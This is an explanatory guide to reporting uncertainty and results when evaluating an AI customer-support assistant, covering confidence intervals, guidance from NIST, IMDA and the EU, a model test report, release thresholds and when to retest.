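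A report that compares models should also give an interval for the difference between their scores, because readers tend to judge differences by whether the error bars overlap. ISED suggests that if two models score 83 and 87 out of 100 and their intervals overlap, there may be no statistical reason to think the second is better. That is right for this example, but overlap is a poor test in general. Arawjo points out that when two 95% intervals only just touch, the p-value is about 0.006, so intervals can overlap even when a difference is significant.

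### What the guidance asks for

Five documents set out what evaluators should do, and the shop doesn't have to follow any of them:

| Guidance | Status | What it covers | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | Draft, January 2026; voluntary | Automated benchmark tests of models and agents | Uncertainty, results for each item, qualified claims |
| International network's best practice | July 2026; voluntary | Automated tests of models | Uncertainty, plus records of logs, versions and settings |
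| IMDA's Starter Kit | Version 1.0, January 2026; voluntary | Applications | Thresholds set in advance, results by category, intervals across runs |
| NIST's TEVV-Athlon | Draft, August 2026; voluntary | AI systems of all kinds | An assessment designed around the organisation's own aims |
| EU general-purpose AI code | Voluntary to sign | Models | Internal validity, external validity, reproducibility |

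NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on AI 800-2 until 31 March 2026. NIST doesn't appear to have finalised it, and the international network's July guidance still links to the January draft. According to Princeton University's comment, the draft's reporting practices include considering item-level results as well as averages, and releasing transcripts, which the draft calls an emerging practice. The Princeton researchers want NIST to also ask for the variation between runs of each task, the worst outcomes and the severity of failures.

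The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wants evaluators to keep full logs of both the tested model and the judge, along with the model version, provider, code version and settings. An evaluator can keep these records without publishing them, but will need them to answer an auditor's questions later. The network's guidance doesn't cover how to interpret results, so the shop can't use it to decide whether 89% is good enough.

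NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes a four-stage method for designing a custom assessment. It suits the shop's situation better than a model benchmark does, but it is mainly for planning a test. NIST accepted comments on the draft until 6 October.

The international network notes that the EU code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to show external validity, internal validity and reproducibility. Internal validity usually means that the result reflects what the evaluator meant to test rather than a fault in the test, such as errors in the answer key. Reproducibility means that others could repeat the evaluation and get a similar result. Signing the code is voluntary, but the EU AI Act's obligations bind developers either way. The chapter is for developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, so it wouldn't apply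 to a business that rents one, but the three criteria are a useful check on any report.

These documents mostly leave the choice of formula to the evaluator. Arawjo complains that recent calls for confidence intervals come without advice on methods for small test sets. For example, the ISED post gives an interval of 74% to 89% for a score of 83 out of 100 without naming the method. The interval matches the Wilson method, whereas the simple formula would give 76% to 90%.

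### Intervals across runs

IMDA advises testers to run a test several times and derive confidence intervals "across runs". Suppose the shop runs its 200 cases five times and gets 175, 177, 178, 178 and 182 passes. The average is 178, or 89%. The standard deviation of the five scores is about 1.3 percentage points, so the standard error of their average is 1.3 / √5, or about 0.6. With only five scores, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78 instead of 1.96, which gives an interval of about 87.4% to 90.6%.

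That interval reflects only run-to-run variation. In NIST AI 800-3's terms, it is an interval for benchmark accuracy, not generalized accuracy. The same 1,000 runs give an interval of about 85% to 93% for accuracy on new cases of the same kind, which is more than twice as wide.

The gap between the two intervals grows with more runs. After 100 runs, the interval across runs would be less than ±0.3 points, while the interval for new cases would still be about ±3.5 points.

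Readers usually need the interval that ISED describes, which is the range of scores to expect from a different set of similar questions. Strictly, a repeat of the same size would score inside the first interval only about 83% of the time, because the repeat is also subject to random variation. Princeton University notes in its comment that NIST's draft counts both the model's randomness and the hypothetical choice of test items as sources of variation. Of the guidance the shop might follow, IMDA's is the most relevant to applications, but on this point the shop should follow the Canadian and American advice.

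Without new runs, staff at the shop can average the five results for each case and calculate the standard error from the spread of the 200 averages, grouping cases that share a help page. They need the results for each case to do this. Someone who has only the five total scores can't check for clusters or make a paired comparison with another version.

The shop can still report the interval across runs if it labels the interval clearly, but existing labels can be hard to interpret. Arawjo quotes an Anthropic label that attributes error bars to "bootstrap sampling within problems", and objects that readers can't tell whether the bars are standard errors or confidence intervals. If the phrase means that Anthropic resampled each problem's repeated runs, the bars also leave out uncertainty about new problems.

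### A weak report and a complete one

Suppose the shop tests version 3.2 of its assistant and tells the retailer, "Our support assistant scored 89% in testing, above our target of 88%, and is ready for launch." Both numbers could be correct, but the retailer couldn't tell whether the test used 20 cases or 2,000, or whether the shop picked the target after seeing the score.

A complete report of the same test fits on a page:

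| Item | What the shop reports |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether version 3.2 can answer customers without staff checking its replies |
| Target population | Conversations that customers start in English in the website's chat window, April to June |
| Source and dates of cases | Opening requests from a random sample of 400 conversations, 1–28 February: 200 about orders, 100 about returns, 100 about refunds |
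| Exclusions | 3,000 of February's 50,000 conversations weren't in English, and 2,000 came from customers who refused permission |
| System version | Assistant 3.2 with its launch model, instructions, filters and temperature, help pages from 3 March and a test copy of the refund tool |
| Trials | One run per case |
| Grading | Two helpdesk staff graded every reply separately. They disagreed on 18, and a third person decided |
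| Overall result | 89.4%, weighted by traffic, with a 95% interval of 86.3% to 92.5% |
| Interval method | Stratified formula for new conversations like February's, treating cases as independent within each topic |
| Results by topic | Orders (60% of traffic): 92%, interval 87–95%. Returns (30%): 88%, interval 80–93%. Refunds (10%): 78%, interval 69–85% |
| Disturbed conditions | With one timeout of the refund tool, 64 of the 100 refund cases passed, and the assistant paid two refunds twice |
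| Threshold | Whole interval above 88%. The manager set this on 15 February, before staff drew the sample |
| Conflicts of interest | The helpdesk team did the grading and didn't build the assistant, but the shop earns money if the retailer licenses it |
| Conclusion | The test doesn't show that version 3.2 meets the threshold |

Both reports describe the same replies, but the short one presents an inconclusive result as a pass. The full one also lets the retailer judge whether the result applies to its own business. If half of the retailer's customers ask for refunds, 89.4% is the wrong figure for its business, but it can reweight the results by topic. The row on sources shows that the shop tested only opening requests, so the result may not hold if the retailer's customers often send several messages.

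If a judge had graded the replies, the shop would also need to report the judge's exact version and instructions, how many replies people checked and the correction it applied. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), from a US fair-housing group and other civil-rights organisations, asks for separate results for each legally protected group when an application affects matters such as housing, lending or jobs. An average over topics wouldn't show that an assistant steers some buyers away from certain neighbourhoods.

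The shop can write most of this report before it tests anything, leaving blanks for the numbers. This makes it harder to drop an awkward result, because the draft already has a row for it. The international network recommends a similar practice called preregistration, in which evaluators document, review and approve their experiments and draft reports before they start work with the model.

### What to keep private

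ISED suggests giving different amounts of detail to the public, to trusted bodies such as governments or independent overseers, and to the system's developers. It suggests withholding dangerous test material, working attack methods and a large part of any test set that future models might train on. Publishing a small part of the set helps readers understand the test, but ISED warns that developers could use the released cases to generate similar training data.

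The Princeton researchers used full transcripts to find the wrong charges and refunds on τ-bench, which final scores alone would have hidden. Princeton University's comment therefore calls on NIST to treat the release of transcripts as a prerequisite for evaluating safety. Releasing transcripts works well for a simulated airline, but the shop's transcripts contain real people's addresses and complaints.

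An analyst can redo the statistics without reading any messages. The shop could release a table with one row per case, giving the case number, topic, help page, result and weight. The retailer's analyst could use it to recalculate the interval, look for clusters and reweight the topics. The table wouldn't let the analyst check the grading, but an outside auditor could do that by reading a random sample of replies under a confidentiality agreement. If the auditor regraded 50 replies and agreed with every verdict, that would rule out a grading error rate above about 6%. This might take a day, which seems reasonable for a system that handles 50,000 conversations a month.

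A small business testing an internal drafting tool could reasonably do less. The international network says it is still an open question what evaluators should prioritise when resources are tight. The number of cases, their source, the system version and the threshold should come first, because recording them takes almost no effort.

### When the interval crosses the threshold

The shop's interval of 86.3% to 92.5% includes the 88% threshold, so the true success rate could be on either side. What the manager should do depends on which mistake would be worse, releasing a poor assistant or holding back a good one. The table gives the approximate chance of release under three possible rules, for a test like this one:

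| True success rate | Release if the estimate is above 88% | Release if the whole interval is above 88% | Release unless the whole interval is below 88% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 13% | under 1% | 82% |
| 88% | 50% | 4% | 99% |
| 90% | 90% | 29% | nearly 100% |
| 92% | nearly 100% | 80% | nearly 100% |

The strictest rule almost never releases an assistant that is two points below the requirement, but it also holds back most assistants that are two points above it. This rule makes sense for an application that moves money without human approval. For a change in tone that staff can reverse within minutes, the first rule is probably good enough. The threshold itself may also depend on human review. According to Princeton University's comment, 90% accuracy may be enough when a person checks the work but inadequate when nobody does.

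Under the manager's rule, version 3.2 can't launch without checks yet. One option is to test more cases. If the score stayed at 89.4%, the lower end of the interval would be above 88% with about 1,900 cases in total. But looking at the results after 400 cases and again later gives a weak assistant two chances to pass. The shop could allow for this by planning both looks in advance and using a 97.5% interval at each, which would raise the total to about 2,500 cases.

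Reading the 50 failures takes much less work. If many have the same cause, staff can fix it and test the new version on a fresh sample. Meanwhile, the shop could launch with staff approving every refund. It has to fix the double payments whatever the overall score.

The manager may also be tempted to lower the threshold to 86%, which the result clears. IMDA allows testers to relax a threshold after the test if they document the change and have evidence for it, for example that failures are minor or that other safeguards will catch them. Staff approval of refunds might be a good reason. The shop should then report the result against both thresholds, with the date of the change, so the retailer can judge the reason.

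When there is no obvious pass mark, IMDA suggests comparing the application with people doing the same job, similar applications, its underlying model or its previous version. These benchmarks are uncertain too. Suppose the shop chose 88% because helpdesk staff answered 176 of 200 randomly chosen emails correctly. The assistant's lead of 1.4 points then has an interval from about −4 to +7, so the test doesn't show which is better. IMDA also suggests basing the pass mark on a quick sample test when nothing else is available. This risks setting it at whatever the assistant already achieves, so the manager should first decide how many wrong answers the business can tolerate.

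### Which changes need a new test

The report describes version 3.2 as it stood in March. IMDA advises testers not only to repeat tests after significant changes but also to update the cases when feedback from users reveals a gap, and to run a smaller subset at scheduled reviews. The shop could adapt this advice as follows:

| Change | What to test |
|---|---|
| New model, instructions, filter or tool | Old and new versions on the same cases, including disturbed conditions |
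| New feature, such as accepting photographs | New cases for the feature, plus the old cases to check that nothing else broke |
| New returns policy | The affected cases with revised expected answers, plus a sample of the rest |
| New group of customers, such as a launch in Poland | A new sample from that group |
| New judge | Stored replies graded again and checked against human labels |
| No known change | A small random sample of recent conversations at regular intervals |

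Repeating the same cases is the right way to find out what an update has broken, but it can't show how well a new feature works or how well the application will serve new customers. The shop should run the full set even when an edit to the instructions looks minor, because small edits can have side effects. IMDA suggests lowering the temperature or rewriting the system prompt when results vary a lot between runs, but either change also calls for a new test.

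In its evaluation of housing recommendations, NFHA identified the risk that a supplier will withdraw the judge model and break the test, and it recommends a documented plan for replacing the judge. The shop should keep the graded replies in case it has to replace the judge. If the supplier withdraws the assistant's model, the shop also needs a new test of the assistant.

Scheduled checks on a small subset take little work, but they find only large faults. With only 50 cases, the assistant could have become several points worse since March without anyone noticing. The shop can pool the monthly samples to get a more precise figure, if it starts a new pool whenever the version changes.
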